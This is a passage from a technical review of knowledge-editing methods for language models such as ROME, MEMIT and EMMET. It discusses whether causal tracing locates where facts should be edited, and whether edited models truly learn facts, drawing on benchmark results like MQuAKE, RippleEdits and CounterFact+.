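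Meng and colleagues gave two reasons for spreading the change across layers. Zhu and colleagues had found that fine-tuned models stay more robust when each parameter changes less. The hidden state at layer 8 is also a sum of contributions from the layers below it, so no single layer has to supply the whole change. In the MEMIT tests, editing more of the chosen layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers or attention modules instead gave considerably worse results.

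After MEMIT writes the change at the subject's name, attention in higher layers must still bring it to the end of the prompt. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured how much each layer added to the score of the edited answer. In a model edited at layers 13 to 17, MLP contributions rose only modestly, while attention contributions spiked in the layers above. In another model, edited at layers 4 to 8, the spike came at layers 17 to 22. ROME edits had produced the same pattern, so dividing the change among several layers does not seem to alter how the model uses it.

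### Ten thousand edits in 2022

The main test was to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into one model. MEMIT and MEND made the edits as a batch, and ROME made them one after another. Fine-tuning trained a single layer on all of them. It used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which the group tuned for this number of edits. Consistency in the table is CounterFact's measure of how similar the model's generated text is to Wikipedia articles.

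| Model | Editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| | MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| | ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| | MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
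| GPT-NeoX | None | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| | MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

Fine-tuning came second on the overall score, but its fluency fell by more than half, and the model could no longer write ordinary text. MEND left GPT-J almost unchanged, which explains its high specificity. ROME's three probability scores were all near 50, about what choosing at random between the true and false objects would give. Its fluency looks tolerable because the text was not very repetitive, but the consistency score of 3.3 means that the text had almost nothing to do with its supposed topic.

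MEMIT kept fluency close to the original level on GPT-J and lost 9.8 points of specificity. On GPT-NeoX, which has more than three times as many parameters, it lost 10.8 points and also scored lower on rewordings. The group tested no other editor on that model, so the result shows that MEMIT works at 20 billion parameters but not how it compares with other editors at that size.

ROME and MEND, the two older editors, failed long before 10,000 edits. In tests at 17 batch sizes, ROME did well up to 10 edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. MEND worked for one edit, declined rapidly from six, and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. For very small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity.

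The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEND, since Meng and colleagues reused the editor from their single-edit tests instead of training one for large batches. MALMEN later showed how much a learned editor could gain from such training. The comparison omits SERAC because its code was not yet public.

On zsRE, the group wrote 10,000 correct facts into GPT-J:

| Editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
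|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.1 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 2.6 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 50.7 | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

MEMIT's overall score looks mediocre only because GPT-J answered 27 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly before editing. An editor with perfect efficacy and generalization that left those answers unchanged would score 52.6. After 10,000 ROME updates, the model got almost none of the unrelated questions right. Plain fine-tuning did better than both older editors, and Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because it optimises for all the facts at once.

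MEMIT had a better overall score than MEND and fine-tuning on each of 27 relations from CounterFact, with 300 edits per relation. All the editors had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, and on that relation MEMIT also traded specificity against generalization. When a batch of up to 700 facts mixed two relations, the result was close to the average of the results for each relation alone.

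Two demonstrations used facts that GPT-J lacked. Within a week of the US elections of 8 November 2022, the group added the results to the model, which then passed 100 per cent of the efficacy tests and 94 per cent of the reworded ones. The group also added the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy in placing those stars from 53 to 86 per cent.

MEMIT was much slower than MEND. For 10,000 edits of GPT-J, MEND took 98 seconds, fine-tuning 29 minutes, MEMIT 7.4 hours and ROME 12.3 hours. MEMIT took about 6.5 hours to find the target states and 0.9 hours to change the weights, with most of the 0.9 hours going to inverting large matrices. The searches for different facts are independent, so they could run in parallel, unlike ROME's, where each edit starts from the model that the previous one produced.

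### ROME and MEMIT as solutions to one problem

The 2022 comparison varied two things at once, since MEMIT replaced ROME's exact constraint with a soft fit and also edited more layers. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, separated them. They describe both methods as pursuing a preservation-memorization objective: keep the layer's outputs for old keys as they were, and make it return the new values for the new keys. ROME solves

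$$\min_W \|WK_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad Wk = v$$

and MEMIT solves

$$\min_W \; \lambda\|WK_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|WK_1 - V_1\|^2$$

Dividing the change among layers is then a separate procedure, which one can add to ROME or remove from MEMIT.

When ROME and MEMIT made single edits to the same layer, using a corrected version of ROME's code, their overall scores over 1,000 CounterFact facts were nearly identical. Both scored 92.3 on GPT-J, and on GPT-2 XL ROME scored 89.6 and MEMIT 89.5. Their generalization scores were also within 0.2 points of each other on these two models. Meng and colleagues had thought the exact constraint probably explained why ROME generalized better at small numbers of edits, but these results give that explanation little support. On Llama-2-7B, a later model from Meta, ROME did generalize better, passing 96.7 per cent of the rewordings compared with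 MEMIT's 91.7, but the difference nearly disappeared when both methods spread their edits over several layers.

The framework also suggests a method that neither paper had tried, an exact constraint for a whole batch. Requiring $WK_1 = V_1$ and solving with Lagrange multipliers, as for ROME, gives

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1}$$

Gupta and colleagues call this method EMMET. With a single edit, the matrix in brackets becomes a number and the formula reduces to ROME's. With many edits, that matrix is often nearly non-invertible, which magnifies rounding errors, so they added $\alpha I$ to it, with $\alpha = 0.1$. EMMET then handled batches of up to 10,000 edits on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, with results very similar to MEMIT's.

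Both methods damaged Llama-2's other abilities to a similar extent, as measured on four standard language tasks. The researchers had hoped that exact edits would do less damage. They argue that fitting the key exactly brings no benefit because the key is only an average over random contexts.

The added term offers a simpler explanation, because it turns the exact constraint back into a soft one. A standard matrix identity gives

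$$R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1 + \alpha I)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1} = RK_1^\top\,(\alpha C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is MEMIT's update with $C_0$ multiplied by $\alpha$. In the worked example, the stabilised method returns 2.85 instead of 3, the same value MEMIT returns with a tenth of the weight on old keys. Gupta and colleagues found that both methods reach the same peak score but that EMMET needs a larger weight on preservation, as expected from the identity. With 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the constraint could not have been exact anyway, because the matrix can hold at most 6,400 independent keys. The experiments therefore show that MEMIT's results are robust to a different weighting, but give little evidence about how an exact batch edit would behave.

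### How much the spreading helps

Gupta and colleagues separated MEMIT's joint solution for a batch of edits from its spreading of those edits over several layers, so they could also run it on a single layer. Single-layer MEMIT handled batches of up to 1,024 edits on GPT-2 XL, 256 on Llama-2-7B and 4,096 on GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, editing several layers worked better on the two GPT models but not on Llama-2. Most of MEMIT's capacity on GPT-J thus comes from solving for the batch jointly, and the extra layers matter mainly for the largest batches. Gupta and colleagues note that GPT-J was easier to edit than the other models, which makes it a poor choice as the only model for testing an editing method.

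In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to how MEMIT divides the gap among layers. A vector calculated for layer 8 may not be the right one to add at layer 3, because the layers in between transform their input. When they inserted each layer's share on its own, the last layer's share raised the probability of the new object by nearly 1, while the first layer's raised it by less than 0.1. This test is harsh, since MEMIT isn't designed for a sixth of the change to suffice by itself. But the further a layer was from the last one, the more its share also differed in direction from a vector calculated directly for that layer.

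Their alternative, BLUE (Boundary Layer Update), edits only the first and last layers of the range and runs a separate search for the target at each. They chose two layers because searches after the first layer needed few or no steps. In GPT-J, the search took an average of 10.5 steps at layer 3, 1.7 at layer 4, 0.1 at layer 5, and none after that.

On GPT-J, after 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's specificity from 63.6 to 74.6 and its fluency from 546 to 621. On Llama-3-8B, it raised efficacy from 65.7 to 99.6. Li and colleagues took the scores for plain MEMIT from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gains. Successive batches also affect a model differently from the single large batch that Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT for.

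## Whether locating a fact tells you where to edit it

The MIT group edited the layers it had identified by causal tracing, and took the success of those edits as evidence that the model stores its facts there. This assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues, at Google and the University of North Carolina, tested that assumption in 2023.

### The average pattern in GPT-2 XL

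To support the inference, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, within the band where MLP outputs had shown strong tracing effects. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both. When they edited attention modules in the late layers instead, the model repeated the new fact without generalizing from it. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

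However, this comparison uses averages over many facts, which can agree even if a fact's trace doesn't help predict the best layer for editing that fact. Suppose layer 18 were the best layer for every edit because of how the editor works, while the tracing peaks of individual facts were scattered between layers 5 and 30 with an average near 18. The averages would match closely, but choosing the layer for each edit from that fact's trace would give worse results than always choosing layer 18.

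### Comparing the trace and the edit for each fact

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They defined the tracing effect at a layer as the largest share of the lost probability that the restoration recovered at any token.

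They then used ROME to write the false object from CounterFact into the model at nine different layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J. (It is layer 5 in ROME's own code, which counts from zero.) Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the gain in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\frac{P_{after}[o^*] - P_{before}[o^*]}{1 - P_{before}[o^*]}$$

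The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and ROME's rewrite score at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If locating a fact showed where to edit it, ROME at layer 6 should have worked better for a fact with a strong tracing effect there than for one whose trace peaks at layer 18.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8 per cent.

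The result also held on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, with ten-layer windows, with tracing effects from the last subject token only, and with a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability disappears. A trace should be most useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but even for these it raised the explained variance only from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent.

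### What the 94.7 per cent measures

The regression's figure for the choice of layer shows that the last layer is a bad place to edit, but it gives little guidance on choosing among the others. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except layer 28, so nearly all the variance between layers must come from the failure there. ROME fails at layer 28 because it writes at the subject's name, and layer 28 is the last in GPT-J, so no later attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

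The average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99 per cent. So few edits failed that there was little variation for causal tracing to predict, so a weak correlation there is weaker evidence against the assumption that locating a fact tells you where to edit it than it would be if the scores had varied widely.

The scores for rewordings are a better test because more of their variation came from something other than the layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent. This gain is larger, but it gives little support to the assumption that locating a fact tells you where to edit it. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edit prompt, rewordings and neighbouring subjects, edits to facts with stronger tracing effects scored somewhat worse at most layers.

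The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. Hase and colleagues added a rough test of essence drift, the damage an edit does to the model's other knowledge about the subject. They had the unedited model write short texts about each subject and measured how much less probable those texts were under the edited model. Later layers generally did better than early ones on this test, the reverse of the trend on the other measures. Including it made the differences between layers smaller and moved the best overall choice towards the middle of the model.

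### Four altered editing tasks

Tracing uses a noisy subject and the true answer, whereas an ordinary edit uses a clean prompt and a false answer. Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task to see whether making it more like tracing would bring the two sets of results into agreement. They tested each variant with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and its last column gives the most that tracing added to the explained variance with any of the four methods, in percentage points.

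| Task | What the edit tries to do | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the ordinary task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more probable on the clean prompt | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

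The result for erasure is surprising because knowing where a fact is should help most when removing it. Only fact forcing showed a link that Hase and colleagues considered worth reporting, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing added 2.7 points with one-layer fine-tuning and 3.2 with five layers, but 0.3 with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT.

Fact forcing and fact amplification both make the true answer more probable, but fact amplification uses a clean prompt, and tracing added little there. The noise in fact forcing must therefore account for the link between tracing results and editing success. This fits Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that tracing partly measures how well a component repairs damage from noise, because fact forcing trains the model to repair the same kind of damage. Fact forcing has no practical use, and even for this task Hase and colleagues got better results by ignoring the traces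 and always editing an early or middle layer.

### What remains of the tracing results

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows which internal states carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Findings about one therefore need not help with the other, and they do not conclude that the traces are wrong. They discussed the methods and their conclusions with Meng and Bau, two of ROME's inventors.

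*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that edits succeed away from the tracing peak because an edit can override what other layers contribute. A large enough change at layer 6 could outweigh information about the old answer that the model adds at layers 10 to 15. The paper summarises the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to the MIT group's conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. If that is right, ROME should work at all of them, whatever the trace of a particular fact looks like. The similar scores across layers in GPT-J are compatible with the conjecture, but they weaken ROME as evidence about storage, because an edit that works equally well at layers 5, 13 and 21 cannot show which of them held the original fact.

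The finding about the last subject token has held up better. Hase and colleagues accept it as a useful result of tracing, but note that the support from ROME still comes from averages and that a comparison for each fact would be stronger evidence.

The researchers note that they tested only short English prompts, two datasets and two models, and they warn that their conclusions may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

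### How an edit can work where the fact is not

ROME's formula suggests why the old fact's location matters so little. The edited matrix returns $v_*$ for the subject regardless of what the layer returned before, and the search for $v_*$ includes no test of whether the layer held the old fact. ROME needs a key that distinguishes the subject from other subjects, and enough layers above the edit for the new value to affect the answer. Most layers of GPT-J meet both conditions.

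Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism of this kind. They study a form of activation patching that copies only one direction of an activation from one prompt to another and leaves the rest unchanged. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be a component's activations on two prompts and $v$ a vector of length one. The patched activation is

$$a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

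Makelov and colleagues show that the patch can make the model answer prompt B as though it were prompt A even when the direction $v$ does not encode the difference between the two prompts.

Consider an MLP layer with two hidden entries, whose down-projection matrix is $(0, 1)$ and so ignores the first entry. For "The Eiffel Tower is in" the activation is $(1, 0)$, and for "The Colosseum is in" it is $(-1, 0)$. The layer returns 0 for both, so it plays no part in telling Paris from Rome. Suppose, however, that later layers would favour "Paris" if this layer ever returned 1. Now patch from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

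$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch makes the layer return 1, and the model places the Colosseum in Paris. The patch combines an entry that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry a dormant pathway.

A rank-one edit can use the same pathway. In the example, changing the matrix from $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ makes the layer return 1 for the Colosseum. The edit works because the output now depends on the first entry, which the original matrix multiplied by zero, even though the layer never stored the Colosseum's location. Real models also have many unused input directions that an edit could use. GPT-J's down-projection matrix maps 16,384 entries to 4,096, so at least three-quarters of the independent directions in its input space have no effect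 on its output.

Makelov and colleagues show that patches along one direction correspond to approximately equivalent rank-one edits, and offer this as an explanation for what Hase and colleagues found. The result establishes that an edit can succeed without a stored fact, but the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J may still store the facts that Meng and colleagues attributed to them. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching in general. On the task of predicting which of two names comes next, they found a direction that does encode the relevant information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

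### Random locations and grammatical facts

A successful edit is evidence for a location only if edits elsewhere would have failed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this for a different behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, a model built on Meta's first Llama. Earlier work had trained classifiers on the activations of each attention head to distinguish true from false answers, then picked the 16 best heads out of 1,024. Adding a fixed vector to each of these heads while the model wrote made its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch tried the same method on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked much less well, often with no visible effect.

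The method calculates its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the 16 heads, so the evidence for those heads, though it looked strong, may only reflect poor vectors at all the others. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible intervention at any given set of heads. They trained a small weight change to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, and restricted its effect to those heads. This worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training the attention output matrices without that restriction, and it often worked just as well at random heads.

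They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five were as effective as the unrestricted training, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the model encodes the behaviour there. Their experiment supports this for truthfulness, which can probably be adjusted in many ways. The conclusion extends to facts in MLP layers only by analogy, though the GPT-J results are consistent with it. Location still mattered somewhat, since the other 19 heads did not match the unrestricted training.

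In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, that what these methods locate may not be facts at all. Under the "knowledge neuron" thesis, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, a fact depends on a handful of MLP neurons, usually two to five. Niu and colleagues applied Dai's search to grammar, using sentences in which "this" or "these" must agree with a noun. In BERT they found one neuron for singular and another for plural. They found the same plural neuron for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun. The search located grammar about as sharply as facts, and in the same upper layers.

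Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less probable. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which has no grammatical number but tends to occur with plural nouns. Switching off the neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues infer that MLP layers store patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns do not constitute knowledge.

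Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical examples with the MIT group's method. The separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared, and they report that it is absent from many factual traces too. This agrees with Hase and colleagues about tracing, but Niu and colleagues reject the wider suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change its behaviour. They think the understanding has been too narrow, and that a good edit would have to involve attention and the whole path to the model's answer. Their grammar results show that the search is not specific to facts, but this alone does not settle whether MLP layers store facts, because a layer could hold both facts and grammar.

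### Locating the lookup instead of the output

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues present evidence that choosing a better location does help. They object to methods such as causal tracing because these measure only a component's effect on the final answer. Edits guided by such methods may change the components that extract a fact and put it in the required form, but leave the layers that supply the fact untouched. A different kind of prompt could then still produce the old answer.

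Guo and colleagues looked directly for the layers that supply a fact. Their main test used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer, and selected the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so there they first identified the components that feed the answer directly into the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

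They edited 16 or 64 facts at a time by fine-tuning only the selected layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing or at random, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. They kept the number of trainable weights equal for the targeted and random choices. Three results stand out for the athletes:

- In multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the editing data, the lookup layers beat the other choices by more than 40 per cent in how often the model picked the new sport.
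- After retraining on the original sports of half the edited athletes, models edited at the traced components recovered as much as 63 per cent of the original answers for the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20 per cent.
- Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits at the traced components, but much less well after edits at the lookup layers.

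The probe result is the weakest of the three, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the layers, and editing those layers should disturb what a probe can read. The other two tests do not have this problem. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions, but relearning was so hard after every kind of edit that this test could not separate the methods. When the task was to change the sport of every player of one sport, for example from basketball to golf, most choices of where to edit did about equally well.

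These findings fit with those from GPT-J. On models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which supports Hase and colleagues' doubts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the model gave the new answer when prompted, which ROME can achieve by editing almost anywhere. Location did matter when Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer returned under a new format or after retraining. They edited by fine-tuning, though, so their results do not show that ROME would benefit from the same choice of layers.

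### A model with known storage locations

All of these studies lack an independent record of where a model stores a fact. Comparing one localization method with another can show that they agree, but not that either is correct. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the information would be stored before the model learned it. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details such as phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

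Boglioni and colleagues trained models on details about 1,200 fictional people, divided into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the weights, drawn from most of the network, with no overlap between groups. When a training example concerned a person in one group, they set the gradient to zero outside that group's weights. Ordinary text could change every weight. The models learned many of the details and did about as well as before on four standard tests of general ability.

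The researchers then used existing methods to try to make the models forget the people in three groups and remember those in the other three. This task, called unlearning, differs from inserting a new fact, but some unlearning methods come from the ROME family. The existing methods did well judging by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks designed to recover the erased details often succeeded. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient method the true list of weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

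This is the clearest evidence that knowing a location can help, at least for removing information. It also suggests why tracing showed no benefit for the erasure task in GPT-J. Hase and colleagues scored erasure by the fall in the answer's probability, and in the OLMo models many methods could suppress an answer without changing the right weights. But Boglioni and colleagues had the correct list of weights only because they had made it. An ordinary model has no such list, and may not keep its facts in so small a share of its weights.

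## Whether the edited model has learned the fact or only repeats it

An editor passes the standard tests if the model produces the new object when prompted with a few wordings of one statement. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly because zsRE could not distinguish a superficial change of wording from a deeper change to the fact. But CounterFact's main scores only compare the probabilities of two objects after short prompts about a single fact. From 2023, other researchers tested edited models with different questions, and most editors did much worse.

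### Facts that follow from the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, looked at the other facts that an edit should change. An edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi to Inter Miami should also change his league and country of residence. They define the ripple effect of an edit $\delta$ as the set $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ of triples that the model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language that Romans speak. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts.

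Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and tests facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. For an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, the six tests are:

| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
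| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother has not changed |

Cohen and colleagues tested three weight-editing methods on five models. Some edits inserted real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the rest inserted false facts about random or popular subjects. The methods changed the targeted fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled ripple effects better, while edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors.

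*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can use an edited fact as one step in a chain of facts. One record changes the creator of the film character WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer should change from Emeryville, where Stanton's employer Pixar is based, to Beijing, the new headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow.

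Each question chains two to four facts, and up to four of them are edited. Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 questions, each in three wordings, and counted a question as answered if the model got any wording right. They made the edits for each question separately. The table gives their GPT-J results, in per cent, on a version of the data that they corrected in 2024 to remove conflicts between edits.

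| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chained question answered | Answered with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the questions, although Zhong and colleagues had kept only chains whose individual facts it could recall. Its weakness at chaining facts therefore explains part of the failure after editing, but not all of it. After ROME edits, the model recalled every fact in 84.6 per cent of the chains. If it had combined edited facts as well as it combined its original ones, it would have answered about $0.846 \times 40.5 = 34$ per cent of the questions, but it answered 7.4 per cent.

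ROME's design may explain this. It changes one layer's output at the subject's name, but the WALL-E question does not contain "University of Glasgow", so the layer never receives the key under which the second edit stored Beijing. When the model writes out its reasoning, it can produce the name first and then use the edit. This may be why step-by-step reasoning raised ROME's score from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent but did not help the unedited model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests 240 two-step questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second. It also scores each step separately to show which one failed.

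### The edited fact in a longer prompt

CounterFact tests specificity with prompts that never mention the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each of these prompts. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. CounterFact checks that the edited model still completes "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French". CounterFact+ uses the same prompt but first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The answer should still be "French", since the added sentence has no bearing on Montesquieu, but existing editors showed low specificity on this test.

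ROME again offers a likely explanation. Darrieux's name makes the edited layer return the new value, and attention in higher layers can carry that value to the end of the prompt, where the model is completing a sentence about someone else. The original neighbour prompts never trigger the edit at full strength. But the word "English" in the prompt could also influence an unedited model, so only the difference between the two models measures the damage from the edit.

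Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether an edited model avoids giving the new object when the prompt makes it the wrong answer. After the Darrieux edit, for example, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also ran the reverse test, editing with the negated statement and then using the ordinary prompt. They tested nine editors from the ROME family, including MEMIT, and made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave exactly the edit's object after MEMIT edits. A lower figure is better in the two columns where only the edit or only the prompt is negated.

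| Test set | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

Adding "not" to the prompt made little difference on three of the four test sets. Liu and colleagues write that all nine editors collapse on all four sets, but their figures contradict this for Wiki-Counterfact, where models given ordinary edits answered the negated prompt with the edit's object only 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

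They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to a model's input to force a chosen output. An editor searches for the smallest change that makes "English" probable after one prompt. The search includes no prompts where "English" should be improbable, so it can create a crude link between the name and the word. The position of the edit makes such a link more likely, because "not" comes after the name and cannot affect the key.

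The main results don't include an unedited model for comparison, and such a model might also handle "not" badly. Some of the errors could come from damage accumulated over 2,000 edits rather than from how a single edit works.

Liu and colleagues then turned each edit into a statement and had the model judge it true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new object for 93.4 per cent of the CounterFact edits but accepted only 37.3 per cent of the matching statements as true. On zsRE, the figures were 96.5 and 48.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the edited model did worse than chance on CounterFact, rejecting most of the facts it had been edited to state. A general tendency to answer "false" would produce the same pattern.

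### Scores that depend on the right answer

The tests so far used new kinds of question. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, kept the question and changed how they scored the answer. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and treat each word as one token. In the usual procedure, the tester does the following:

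1. Give the model the exact question from the edit and check whether its top prediction is "Wilhelm".
2. Add the correct word "Wilhelm" to the prompt, whatever the model predicted, and check whether the next prediction is "Conrad".
3. Add "Conrad", check for "Röntgen", and stop, because the right answer has three tokens.
4. Report the share of tokens that matched.

Supplying the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing, a technique from language model training. A model whose first prediction is "Albert" could still score two out of three, because "Wilhelm Conrad" reveals most of the answer. In ordinary use, the model has to continue from its own first word without being given the answer's length. CounterFact's original efficacy score avoids teacher forcing only because it does not require the model to write an answer.

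In the stricter procedure, the question follows a task instruction, the model writes until it reaches a natural stopping point such as a full stop, and a second language model judges the answer. Yang and colleagues applied both procedures to single edits of Llama-2-7B-chat, a conversational version of Meta's Llama 2. They used zsRE, CounterFact and their own benchmark QAEdit, which has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. On QAEdit they tested only questions the model had got wrong before the edit. Each cell gives reliability (their word for efficacy) under the usual procedure, then under the stricter one.

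| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (corrected code) | 0.964 / 0.741 | 0.996 / 0.836 | 0.955 / 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 / 0.685 | 0.997 / 0.797 | 0.929 / 0.552 |
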